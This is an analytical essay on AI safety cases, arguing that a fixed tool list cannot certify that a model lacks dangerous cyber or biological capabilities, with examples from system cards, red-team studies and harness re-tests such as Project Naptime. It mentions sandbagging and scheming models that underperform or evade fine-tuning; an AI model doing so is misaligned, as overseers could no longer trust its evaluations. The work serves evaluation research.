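# Why no fixed list of specialist tools can certify an inability claim

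## What an inability claim says and where the tools come in

An inability claim is the claim that an AI model cannot perform a dangerous task at a stated level, even with no safeguards. Examples of such tasks are breaking into a power station's control system and helping to design a new pathogen. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic make these claims when they release a model, and base them mainly on tests. Evaluators give the model software tools and tasks that resemble the dangerous one, then count its successes. If it succeeds rarely enough, the company concludes that the model lacks the capability and releases it without the protections that a more dangerous model would need.

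The software is part of the test because a language model by itself only produces text. A harness, also called a scaffold, is the program around the model that runs the commands the model writes. It returns the output, and the model then writes its next command. The harness also gives the model its tools. Some are general, such as a web browser or a Python interpreter. Others are specialist tools that serve one field. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into something like readable source code, and a structure predictor computes the shape of a protein. A tool list is the set of tools that an evaluator, or a standard that evaluators follow, fixes before the test. How much the list matters depends on the safety argument that uses the test result.

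### Safety cases and the three ways to argue

That argument usually takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is decommissioned. Aviation, railways and offshore engineering also use safety cases.

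*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three arguments a developer could make about an AI system. An inability argument holds that the system cannot do the dangerous thing even without safeguards. A control argument holds that it cannot do so given the safeguards in place, and a trustworthiness argument holds that it could but consistently will not. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) still treats a hierarchy of inability, control and alignment as common ground in the literature. Inability is the simplest of these arguments and, where it is true, the most robust, because it still holds if a user talks the model out of its refusals or a thief copies the model and removes its safeguards.

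### The template, from the top down

Goemans and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute wrote out an inability argument for cyberattacks step by step. They offered it as a proof of concept and said that some of its claims could turn out false. Two kinds of inference connect the steps. Decomposition splits a broad claim into parts and needs a side-claim that no part is missing. Substitution replaces an untestable claim with a similar testable one and needs a side-claim that the replacement is representative.

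The template's top-level objective is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues keep this wording qualitative because they think nobody can yet reliably measure such a system against a numerical risk threshold. The template then splits cyberattacks into conventional ones, which defenders already know, and novel ones, for which it relies on monitoring after release. It divides the conventional attacks into risk models, each of which names an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert" uses the system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. This person might be a data analyst with no security training, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to work. The danger is that the system raises the analyst to the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years in the profession. Goemans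 and colleagues begin with the easiest harmful scenarios because they reason that a system too weak for those is unlikely to be of high concern elsewhere.

Nobody can test the claim on a real power grid, so evaluators substitute capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, security exercises that the player solves by finding a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system. These proxy tasks suit automatic scoring because the player either finds the string or does not. One suite covers finding vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them. Each has a capability threshold, the level of performance at which evaluators treat the model as dangerous. To set it, they need to know how well a non-expert and an apprentice do on the same tasks with only internet search, ideally from an experiment and otherwise from expert estimates. Goemans and colleagues note that the substitution can go wrong because an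 evaluator under commercial pressure has a reason to pick tasks at which the model does badly.

In the test, the model may work alone, work with a human who gives hints, or assist human volunteers whose results the evaluators compare with those of people without it. The runs in which the model works alone matter even when the worry is a human attacker, because a technically skilled person could build an agent around the model that does better than that person would by chatting with it. If the score stays below the apprentice's, the argument still needs one more side-claim, that the evaluators did not under-elicit the model.

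### Where the tools enter

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task, using prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) and computing power. Under-elicitation occurs when a test result is lower than better elicitation would have achieved. How hard evaluators must try depends on the attacker in the risk model. Goemans and colleagues call their most demanding standard "state-of-the-art" elicitation. It typically includes good prompts, fine-tuning, a harness and tools such as a web browser. Evaluators keep revising all of these on practice tasks until the model no longer fails for spurious reasons and further work yields little. Ideally, they stop only when they know of no approach that would predictably bring a large improvement.

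That stopping rule refers to what the evaluators know at the time. Under the template, they keep their knowledge current by following public leaderboards, code repositories and new papers for improvements that others have made to similar models. Some actors have incentives not to disclose their improvements, which Goemans and colleagues treat as a defeater, their term for a reason why the evidence may fail to support a claim. For example, a criminal group with a harness that doubles a model's success rate would not post it on a leaderboard, so an evaluator who reads every leaderboard would not know of it. Goemans and colleagues propose setting the capability threshold conservatively, so that some unseen improvement would not yet make the model dangerous.

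The descriptions of the attackers also involve tools, though less visibly. The data analyst has commercial AI models and basic AI-enabled tools. A security practitioner can repurpose commercial software for penetration testing (authorised break-ins that expose weaknesses). A moderately resourced state has proprietary information and its own specialised tooling. The right tool list for a test is therefore whatever the attacker would have. An evaluator can look up which tools are on sale to the analyst, but the state's list is secret.

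The last side-claim in the template is that the team has identified all the key sources of under-elicitation. The template lists two: "prosaic" under-elicitation, which means too little effort by the evaluators, and sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms. Goemans and colleagues leave the claim that these are all "as an assumption unsupported by evidence". They also assume that every attack is either conventional or novel, which is harmless because any attack that is not conventional is novel by definition. The two sources of under-elicitation are not exhaustive by definition. The glossary defines the prosaic kind as falling short of what the attacker could *reasonably foreseeably* achieve. If a tool that nobody could reasonably have foreseen raises the model's score, the earlier shortfall involved neither lax evaluators nor a deceptive model, so the template does not account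 for it. Goemans and colleagues concede the general point in their conclusion, where they describe uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

### From "failed with these twelve tools" to "cannot"

An invented example shows how easily a reader can miss the step. An evaluator tests a model on forty CTF tasks and puts the threshold at fifteen, the score of a typical apprentice. The model gets twelve tools, among them a command line, a browser, a decompiler and a fuzzer (a program that bombards software with malformed inputs until something crashes). It solves four tasks. The summary of the report reads: "The model cannot raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice." A careful reviewer writes out what lies between the score and the summary:

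1. With these twelve tools, the model solved four tasks of forty.
2. With these twelve tools, it would stay below fifteen however often the evaluator repeated the test.
3. With any tools that a non-expert could get hold of, it would stay below fifteen.
4. A model that stays below fifteen cannot raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice.

The logs establish the first line, repeated runs support the second, and the experiments with human players support the fourth. For the third line, the reviewer finds that the evaluator followed published guidelines, tried many prompts and watched the leaderboards. These steps are to the evaluator's credit, but they cover only tools that somebody had already described in public. Suppose a student then releases a free add-on that rewrites the decompiler's output in a form the model handles better, and the model solves nineteen tasks. The first two lines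 are still true, but the third is false, so the summary is no longer supported, even though nobody made a mistake in the test.

In one biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model receives daily sequencing data from an experiment in which bacteria-infecting viruses and plasmids (small rings of DNA) evolve together, and has to predict the next mutations. The card lists the model's tools as Python, standard sequence-analysis software, and models from the ESM, Evo and Boltz families, which are specialist AI systems for proteins and DNA. Lower scores are better, and the provisional threshold was 9.40. Astra scored 13.13, and a version trained not to refuse requests scored 12.58. OpenAI says the threshold was difficult to set and based it on an empirical baseline, internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The result is informative because the model missed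 the threshold by a wide margin even with strong tools, but it applies only to those tools.

### The claims that stand in late 2026

OpenAI has given up the inability claim for cyberattacks at the highest level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for rating dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level, called Critical and ranked above High, if it can do either of two things without human intervention. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6, the generation before Astra, below Critical, and explained in the preview version of the card that the models had been unable in testing to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical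 capability in Astra, and in September it declared the threshold met. This does not refute the earlier claim, which concerned a weaker model, but OpenAI attaches a relevant condition to its description of Astra, saying the model can do these things "with the right tools and access".

OpenAI's assessment also no longer uses the CTF tasks at the centre of the 2024 template. The company retired its internal set because recent models had saturated it, and replaced it with harder tests of exploit-writing. A model can be rated Critical and still fail some tests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that both models in the successor generation, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, are rated Critical in cybersecurity, but that in tests by the security firm Irregular no model broke a fully protected target and the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved.

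The inability claim survives in biology, where OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 High but not Critical. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each new system card at length, doubts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the models deserve the Critical label but is not confident that they don't. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, examined a variant with no biological safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes and no distinct increase in capability.

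Testing a variant without safeguards matters because a refusal can look like an inability. OpenAI's biology model GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights (the numbers that fix a model's behaviour) as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), Astra refused 29.2% of the questions on one test of hazardous biological knowledge and answered 63.3% correctly, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and answered 78.3% correctly. Judging the underlying model by Astra's score alone would underrate it by 15 points. OpenAI cautions that such tests measure specific capabilities and do not fully examine the capacity to cause biological harm.

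Anthropic uses a control argument to justify its general releases. It sells one underlying model in two forms, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that cybersecurity and biology safeguards make it possible to offer Fable to everyone. For the most serious biological danger, however, the company still makes an inability claim, that the model does not reach CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but complains that Anthropic never says what result would have crossed the threshold. He had objected earlier, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, that Anthropic had reworded the threshold so that significant help to attackers was no longer enough and the model had to substitute for scarce, world-leading experts. A developer can thus maintain an inability claim by redefining the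 task, with no new evidence about the model.

The evidence for the CB-2 decision includes an exercise in which teams of experts worked with Mythos 5.2. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic reports that no team's plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility and that the teams ran into significant operational problems. It attributes these problems at least partly to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model's capability. If so, the low scores partly reflect the teams' software, and a team with better software might have scored higher with the same model.

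## The argument against a fixed list, premise by premise

The doubt about Anthropic's expert teams applies to any failed test, and a little notation makes it an argument readers can check.

### The claim and the test

Call any collection of tools that someone could give to a model a toolset. Let S(T) be the model's score when it works with toolset T and the people running it do everything else as well as they can, from the prompts to the number of attempts. Let θ be the capability threshold. Let R be the attacker's reach, meaning every toolset that the attacker could obtain or build at any time while the claim is in force. The inability claim is then:

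S(T) < θ for every toolset T in R

An evaluator who works from a tool list L has measured S for one toolset and found:

S(L) < θ

In the invented test with forty CTF tasks, L was the twelve tools, θ was fifteen tasks and S(L) was four. R is much larger than L because it includes whatever the attacker could build as well as download, and because it covers a period of time. If a company sells a model for a year based on one test, R includes tools written later that year, which the fixed list L leaves out.

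To get from the result to the claim, the evaluator needs a further premise that connects L with the rest of R. Any of these would do, with one repair to coverage:

- Coverage: L contains every toolset in R.
- Dominance: S(T) ≤ S(L) for every T in R.
- Bounded gain: S(T) ≤ S(L) + g for every T in R, where the evaluator knows the number g and S(L) + g is still below θ.

A list that covers every tool an attacker could give the model supports an inability claim only if extra tools never make the model do worse. But a model with fifty tools may pick the wrong one, or use up its token budget (the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt) on manuals, and do worse than it would with the right three. An evaluator who relies on coverage must therefore also test smaller selections from the list, or show that the model chooses well among its tools. Full coverage is impossible against an attacker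 who can write software, because some of that attacker's tools do not exist yet.

The inability claim follows directly from dominance. L need not contain the attacker's own tools, only tools at least as good, so an evaluator who gives the model a strong commercial decompiler can probably skip a weaker free one. Evaluators can sometimes secure dominance over a whole class of tools by giving the model what those tools would provide. If a model cannot exploit a flaw even when told where it is, no tool for finding flaws will help it exploit that one. A tool that helps in another way, such as by testing exploits automatically, still might.

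Bounded gain assumes the least of the premises, so it is the easiest to defend. With a score of four and a threshold of fifteen, the evaluator can tolerate a gain of up to ten tasks, but the student's add-on in the example raised the score by fifteen. Dominance is the special case in which the bound, g, is zero. An evaluator who requires a safety margin between score and threshold is assuming that g is no larger than the margin.

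All of these premises concern toolsets that the evaluator did not test. Running the list on more tasks sharpens the estimate of S(L) but gives little evidence about other toolsets. Support for these premises has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of what tools the attacker can get, a record of how much new tools have raised scores before, or a reason why the task would stay hard whatever the tools. This argument against using a fixed list as a certificate is hard to fault logically, but how much it matters in practice is an open question.

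### What a success settles and a failure leaves open

The inability claim covers every toolset in R, so a single toolset within the attacker's reach that takes the model over the threshold refutes it, even if the model fails with all the others.

The success has to be genuine. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. Before letting it browse the web while it solved CTF tasks, they had another model, o3, search for every site that carried solutions so they could block those sites. Otherwise, a high score might have shown only that the model could look up the answer. The toolset also has to lie within R, so a success with software that exists only inside an AI company does not refute a claim about a data analyst with $1,000.

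A failure with L is compatible with the claim and also with its opposite. It is still evidence, and probability theory gives a way to see how much. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, set out a rule for what a second piece of evidence adds to a first. Let C be the inability claim, E1 the failures so far and E2 a new failure:

P(C | E1 and E2) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1)

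If the claim is true, the model fails with every toolset in R, so the numerator of the right-hand fraction is 1, chance results aside. The increase in confidence then depends on how likely the new failure was anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator is 60% sure of the claim and tries another decompiler, similar to the one already on the list. A model that is dangerous with the right tools would fail here 95% of the time, having already failed with the first decompiler. The denominator is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98, and confidence rises from 60% to 61%. If the evaluator instead tries a very different tool, with which a dangerous model would fail only half the time, the denominator is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and confidence rises to 75%. A long list of similar tools is therefore not much better evidence than a short one, and a list becomes more informative as its tools become more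 varied.

None of this implies that a missing tool would have made the difference, since extra tools often don't help. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to solve CTF tasks with a browser available, and an automatic classifier found that the trained model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time. Browsing turned up something that helped with the task only 4% of the time. Three further techniques, including generating several possible next steps and choosing the best, each added at most four percentage points. Most of the failures they saw had little to do with cybersecurity. The model misjudged time limits, garbled its commands to tools, or gave up early and guessed.

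In the same study's biology tests, improvement came mainly from browsing and from training that removed the model's refusals. So a tool can matter a lot in one field and very little in another, depending on what limits the model. An evaluator can often identify that limit by reading the transcripts of failed runs, so the transcripts give some support to bounded gain that the score alone does not.

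### What "certify" can mean

Readers of a certificate may take it in at least three ways, and the argument does not have the same force against each.

One kind of certificate is a proof, whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. The argument rules out such a proof for any attacker who can build or download new tools. Nobody has a complete description of R, so nobody can derive a statement about all of it from a test of one member. This result is modest because safety engineers seldom offer proofs. Barrett and colleagues count a safety case as sound if its deductive steps are valid and its inductive steps pass a credibility threshold fixed beforehand.

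More often, certifying means having justified high confidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* quotes a definition that requires a safety case to be convincing, intelligible and logically valid, and to cover one stated use of the system in one stated setting. Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and challenging safety cases, sets a demanding version of this standard. Confidence is "indefeasible" when developers have dealt with doubts so thoroughly that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision.

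A fixed list cannot meet that standard by itself. The possibility of a tool like the student's add-on is a credible doubt that would change the decision. Barrett and colleagues would class it as an undercutting defeater, which leaves the evidence intact but breaks the step from the evidence to the claim. Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved doubt leaves the claim it affects unsupported, along with every claim that depends on that claim, up to the top-level one. The developer has to refute the doubt, change the system or the argument, or assess the size of the remaining risk and accept it. High confidence is therefore still possible, provided someone supports dominance or bounded gain with evidence from outside the list.

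Certification can also mean conformity with a procedure. Such a certificate records that the evaluator ran the listed tools in the prescribed way and that the score stayed under the threshold. New tools cannot make it false. It is useful because it makes results comparable between companies and makes it harder for an evaluator to leave out an inconvenient tool.

Conformity can also serve as indirect support for a safety claim. Barrett and colleagues cite ISO 26262 for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software, which define how much rigour a given level of risk calls for, and note that frontier AI has no such standard. Goemans and colleagues still accept conformity as indirect evidence that elicitation was adequate, and mention published elicitation guidelines and audits of a company's quality management. However, a reader may mistake a certificate of conformity for justified confidence.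 To justify that confidence with a fixed list, somebody would have to show that models that stay below the threshold with the listed tools also stay below it with the tools attackers actually use, which is bounded gain again.

### Barnett and Thiergart on upper bounds

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but never upper bounds, and that more thorough testing of the present kind will not change this. Barnett and Thiergart are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its pessimism about advanced AI.

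Their main reason is that nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has drawn out the best a model can do. More training, a new harness or a new way of interacting with the model may each turn failure into success. On one benchmark they cite, a new harness took GPT-4 Turbo from exploiting 5% of one class of software flaw to 71% on the first attempt. They add that models learn from the material in front of them. A model that has most of the skills for an attack may pick up the missing ones during the attempt, so low scores on the separate skills do not guarantee a low score on the whole attack. A tool's manual is also material a model can learn from, so a new tool can add knowledge as well as a function.

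Fine-tuning, the usual remedy for under-elicitation, is limited on their account because evaluators can train a model on known kinds of vulnerability but have no examples of the kinds that humans have not discovered. Likewise, evaluators can only test for dangers that somebody has thought of.

This argument is right about proof, but it goes too far if it is taken to mean that failed tests give no grounds for confidence. A long record of failure is why nobody seriously worries that a model from 2019 would carry out a cyberattack with the right harness. Barnett and Thiergart make the more careful claim that a failure to elicit a capability is not strong evidence of its absence "on its own".

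They also concede that when the worry is misuse, evaluators need only consider what people can get out of a model, not its full potential. It is then enough for evaluators to be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. In the notation above, R shrinks from all possible toolsets to those a particular attacker can reach, and the evaluator's best score only has to match or beat that attacker's.

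The concession does not cover an AI system that pursues its own aims. Such a system might use abilities that no human evaluator found, which would make the comparison with human attackers irrelevant. Even for misuse, Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that existing evaluations fell short, and that evaluators would probably need an advantage that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or the ability to fine-tune it. Evaluators would lose that advantage if someone stole the weights.

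### Replacing the attacker with a red team

The concession suggests a method. Evaluators choose an attacker, then assemble a red team (people who play the attacker's part) with at least as much skill, money, time and access to the model. If the team tries its best and cannot get the model over the threshold, the attacker presumably cannot either. Such a team is called a bounding adversary because it is at least as dangerous as the attacker it stands in for. Judging whether the team is good enough means comparing labour and resources, which is far easier than judging whether anyone has found the model's true maximum. For example, fifty full-time professionals with an unrestricted model and a large computing budget are more capable than one amateur with a laptop.

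The method works for a deployment that does not change. If tools or training methods improve after the test, the team's result is out of date, and the developer has to forecast the improvements or test again.

This is a good reply to the argument, but it gives up the fixed list. A capable attacker who lacks a tool finds or writes one. A red team limited to twelve approved tools cannot do this, so its results no longer bound what such an attacker can do. The team is useful because it can depart from the list, and the description of the attacker stays fixed instead. How well the method works depends on which attacker is described.

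The red team has a large advantage over a lone novice, such as the data analyst with $1,000 and a few weeks in the template of Goemans and colleagues. It can use every public tool that the novice could find, and it has the skill to combine them. Barnett and Thiergart agree that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs. But comparing the team with one novice is misleading when the claim covers all novices. Suppose a thousand novices try independently, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a harness that works. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A red team fifty times as likely as any single novice to find that harness would find it only 5% of the time. Real attackers are probably fewer, and a methodical team does not search by luck, but the relevant comparison is still with the best result from the whole group. Novices also benefit from tools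 that other people publish for lawful purposes. The red team has the same tools on the day of the test, but a month later the novice may have better ones.

A state's resources are harder to bound. Barnett and Thiergart observe that evaluators may not match them and cannot easily find out what they are, because the information is secret. For example, Goemans and colleagues note that a state may hold a private database of vulnerabilities and could fine-tune a model on better examples than the evaluators have. Their general remedy, a conservative threshold, is hard to apply here because nobody can say how conservative it should be without knowing what the state has.

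An evaluator could partly avoid this problem by claiming that the model adds little to what a state can already do, instead of claiming that the state cannot get dangerous performance from it. A state with skilled hackers may gain little from a model that is worse than they are, and may find it easier to attack directly than to spend money on elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart allow this for systems that do not greatly exceed human ability, except those that make dangerous work possible at scale, which could be worth the investment even if they are less skilled than people. The exception now covers the leading models in cybersecurity, given that OpenAI rates its own as able to attack well-defended targets without human help.

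When a company publishes a model's weights, the attacker can be anyone, now or later. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at the company seriously tried to construct a bounding adversary. They imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the ability to collect data in the dangerous field, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not have trained such a model from scratch but could train it further. The team then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods. They trained one version to stop refusing and to answer biology questions with a browser. Some of its training used laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors that o3 had inserted. They trained another version on 264 CTF tasks in a command-line environment with several packages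 for penetration testing.

The retrained models scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test and on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High level. On simulated networks that require a chain of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The team also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional-level CTF task to solve 75% of them. They thought that many attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code for flaws, but might deter one who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

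This was a stronger test than a fixed list would have been. The stand-in had more computing power and training skill than nearly anyone outside the leading companies, but it had no such advantage in tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their harnesses were basic, and that specialist software, or a harness that delegates work to several copies of the model, might have raised the scores. Their training data also contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

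The team also had a deadline. METR (2025), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss lists both recommendations that the company adopted and some that it did not. Such limits are understandable before a release, but people who hold the weights have no deadline.

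No team can match what the whole research community will develop over several years. Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss in August 2025 can still pair it with the harnesses of late 2026. Watching for improvements does not solve the problem, because the developer cannot take the model back. Goemans and colleagues conclude that a safety case for a model with published weights needs more foresight than other safety cases. For such a model, the bounding adversary supports a claim about the day of release, and that support weakens over time.

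Wallace and colleagues also rely partly on an argument that is less vulnerable to new tools. They compare gpt-oss with other models whose weights were already public, and find that on most biology tests one of these already scored at or near the same level. If a new tool helps all such models about equally, the release adds little danger even when the scores rise. The comparison replaces the inability claim with a claim about marginal risk. It fails if a tool suits one model better than its rivals, and the team did not retrain the rival models to check. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could eventually bring public models past the dangerous level.

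### Putting a number on confidence

An evaluator who cannot have proof and settles for high confidence still has to work out how high that confidence is. Goemans and colleagues wrote their template as a set of claims that are either supported or not, and proposed attaching probabilities as future work. Barrett and colleagues, in a project of the AI governance programme at Arcadia Impact, did this using Assurance 2.0. The evaluator assigns a probability to each claim at the bottom of the argument and to each side-claim, then combines them to get probabilities for the claims above.

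They compared two ways of combining the probabilities. The product method multiplies them, assuming the claims are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts (one minus each probability) and subtracts the total from one, which gives a cautious lower limit. They tried both on a small part of the template, the claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. This part has seven elements. Three are claims that monitoring detects the attack within a day, that the developer revises the safety case within five days, and that the system goes offline within one more day. Another three are side-claims about the evidence for each of these, and the last is a side-claim that the steps follow one another without delay.

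With illustrative confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 in the three claims, and similar values for the side-claims, the product method gave about 0.2. The sum-of-doubts method gave zero because the doubts added up to more than one. Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95% for the whole argument. If all seven elements have the same probability p, the product method requires p^7 = 0.95, so p is about 0.993. The sum of doubts gives nearly the same figure, because a total doubt of 0.05 allows each element about 0.007. Longer arguments require more confidence in each element, about 99.9% if there are fifty. Barrett and colleagues expect that confidence in a completed version of the template could easily fall very low, even to zero.

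The seven elements concern detection and shutdown, and the inputs were illustrations, so these figures do not measure the danger from missing tools. But the same arithmetic applies to the reviewer's four lines from the invented CTF test. Suppose the evaluator is 99% sure of each of the measured score, its stability under repetition, and the link between the tasks and real attacks. To be 95% sure overall, the evaluator must be about 98% sure of the remaining line, that no other tools within reach would lift the model over the threshold. More runs with the same list can raise confidence in the score and its stability, but will hardly change it for the remaining line.

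Barrett and colleagues estimated the probability that doubts about elicitation point to real defects in the argument. Lacking human experts, they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned each a role such as economist or policy analyst. The instances gave probabilities over up to five rounds, with a summary of the previous round before each new one, until their answers roughly agreed. The panel's probabilities were 62% for evaluators' limited view of other people's improvements, 73% for attackers' private data, and 19% for a model that evades fine-tuning by scheming.

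Those percentages deserve little weight. The researchers checked the method on 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, and it was better calibrated than the human forecasts they compared it with. But a question such as whether private data undermines an evaluation has no outcome to check against. The narrow spread between repeated runs shows that the model's answers are consistent, but not that they are accurate. Barrett and colleagues also expected further work on the safety case to reduce most of the doubts.

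The combining rules are also flawed because every additional claim lowers the total. A thorough safety case that spells out its assumptions therefore scores worse than a careless one that leaves them out, and deleting the line about other tools would raise the score. In a survey of 19 safety practitioners that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 viewed such quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend using the numbers to compare versions of an argument but advise against trusting the absolute values, and Barrett and colleagues agree after trying it. They suggest that the most realistic target may be for developers and regulators to share a detailed understanding of the risks and of the work done to reduce them.

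They also suggest changing the claim itself. A developer can make a strong claim with low confidence or a weaker claim with high confidence. The weaker claim can include a probability, for example that the chance of harm above a stated number of dollars or lives is no more than some percentage. For tools, this would mean replacing "the model cannot do it" with something like "there is at most a 10% chance that a technical non-expert, using tools that become available before April 2027, will get this model to solve fifteen of the forty tasks". The attacker, the date and the tolerated error are explicit, so a critic can dispute each one. To defend the 10%, the developer would need to know how often new tools have raised scores in the past, and by how much.

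## How much a change of tools has changed test scores

Several teams have taken a model that did badly on a cybersecurity test, changed its tools or the rest of its harness, and got a far higher score. Usually something else changed too, such as the number of attempts or the wording of the prompt, so readers cannot credit the whole gain to the tools.

### Project Naptime

Barnett and Thiergart cite a jump in scores from 5% to 71%. The 5% is the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer overflow tasks in CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that Meta released in 2024. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The model read the source code of a short program and had to reply with one input that would trigger the flaw. It had no tools and could not write out any reasoning. Meta's researchers concluded that language models were unlikely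 to disrupt cyberattack or defence "in their present states".

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability-hunting team Project Zero, thought the format unrealistically difficult, because human researchers work by repeated trial and correction. Their harness, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length and take up to 16 steps per attempt. It supplied a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger for inspecting a program as it runs, and a reporter that passes the answer to an automatic check. They ran both Meta's prompt and their own harness up to twenty times and counted the best attempt on each buffer-overflow task:

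| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |

Most of GPT-4 Turbo's gain from 2% to 100% came from the harness, which alone raised its score on a single attempt to 71%. The 2% baseline came from a repeat of Meta's test, for which Meta had reported 5%. Retries without the harness raised the score to 20%, and every success earned only half marks, for an input that happened to be roughly the right length. With both the harness and retries, ten attempts were enough to reach 100%.

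Glazunov and Brand did not remove the parts of their harness one at a time, though, so their results cannot separate the contribution of the debugger from the effect of letting the model think before it answered. A side experiment gives another reason for caution about crediting the tools. When they added one sentence to the prompt telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it, Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 26% to as much as 72% over twenty attempts with the same tools.

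The benchmark's other memory tests ask the model to make a program crash. GPT-4 Turbo originally scored 16% on these tests. The usual summary, a rise from 24% to 76%, starts from the previous top score of any model. Glazunov and Brand also added AddressSanitizer, a checking tool that turns hidden memory errors into visible crashes. With Meta's prompt and one attempt, this doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score to 32%, because some successes had previously gone uncounted, although the model was doing nothing differently. With one attempt, Naptime added only four points to that. With twenty attempts, the model scored 76% with Naptime and 42% without it. After Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended shortcut from some of the tasks, those two scores fell to 55% and 32%.

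The gain also depended on the model. On buffer overflows, the same harness added 69 points to GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score and three to GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model has to chain several tool calls together reliably before a complex harness helps it much. An evaluator therefore cannot use the gain, g, measured on last year's model as the bound for this year's, because a tool that made no difference to the older model may make a large difference to the newer one.

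Glazunov and Brand cautioned that short exercises with a guaranteed flaw are far from open-ended security research. By November 2024, Project Zero had also used Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, outside the benchmark. The system, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, found an unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, in time for its developers to fix it before release (Willison, 2024). One find cannot show how much the tools contributed, but it makes the benchmark gains harder to dismiss as a product of easy tasks.

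### InterCode-CTF

In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) argue for prize competitions, citing Naptime and a second re-test, done at Palisade Research, where they work. They report that five weeks of elicitation raised GPT-4o's score on a benchmark called InterCode-CTF from 40% to 92%. The 92% is GPT-4o's score, but the 40% is from an older model, GPT-4.

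Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and other models in *InterCode*, a framework in which a model writes a command, sees the result and corrects itself. This was a year before GPT-4o existed. The same Princeton group then added 100 CTF tasks from a practice site for high-school students. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), the original report of Palisade's work, correctly credits the 40 solved tasks out of 100 to GPT-4.

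Palisade also measured a proper baseline for GPT-4o. It dropped 15 tasks, most of which relied on internet resources that were no longer available, and ran a harness close to the original on the other 85. With one attempt per task, GPT-4 solved 47% and GPT-4o solved 30%. With ten attempts, GPT-4o solved 50%. With Palisade's agent and five attempts, it solved 92%. The gain for the same model on the same tasks is therefore 62 points, ten more than the commonly quoted figure, and retries account for about 20 of those points.

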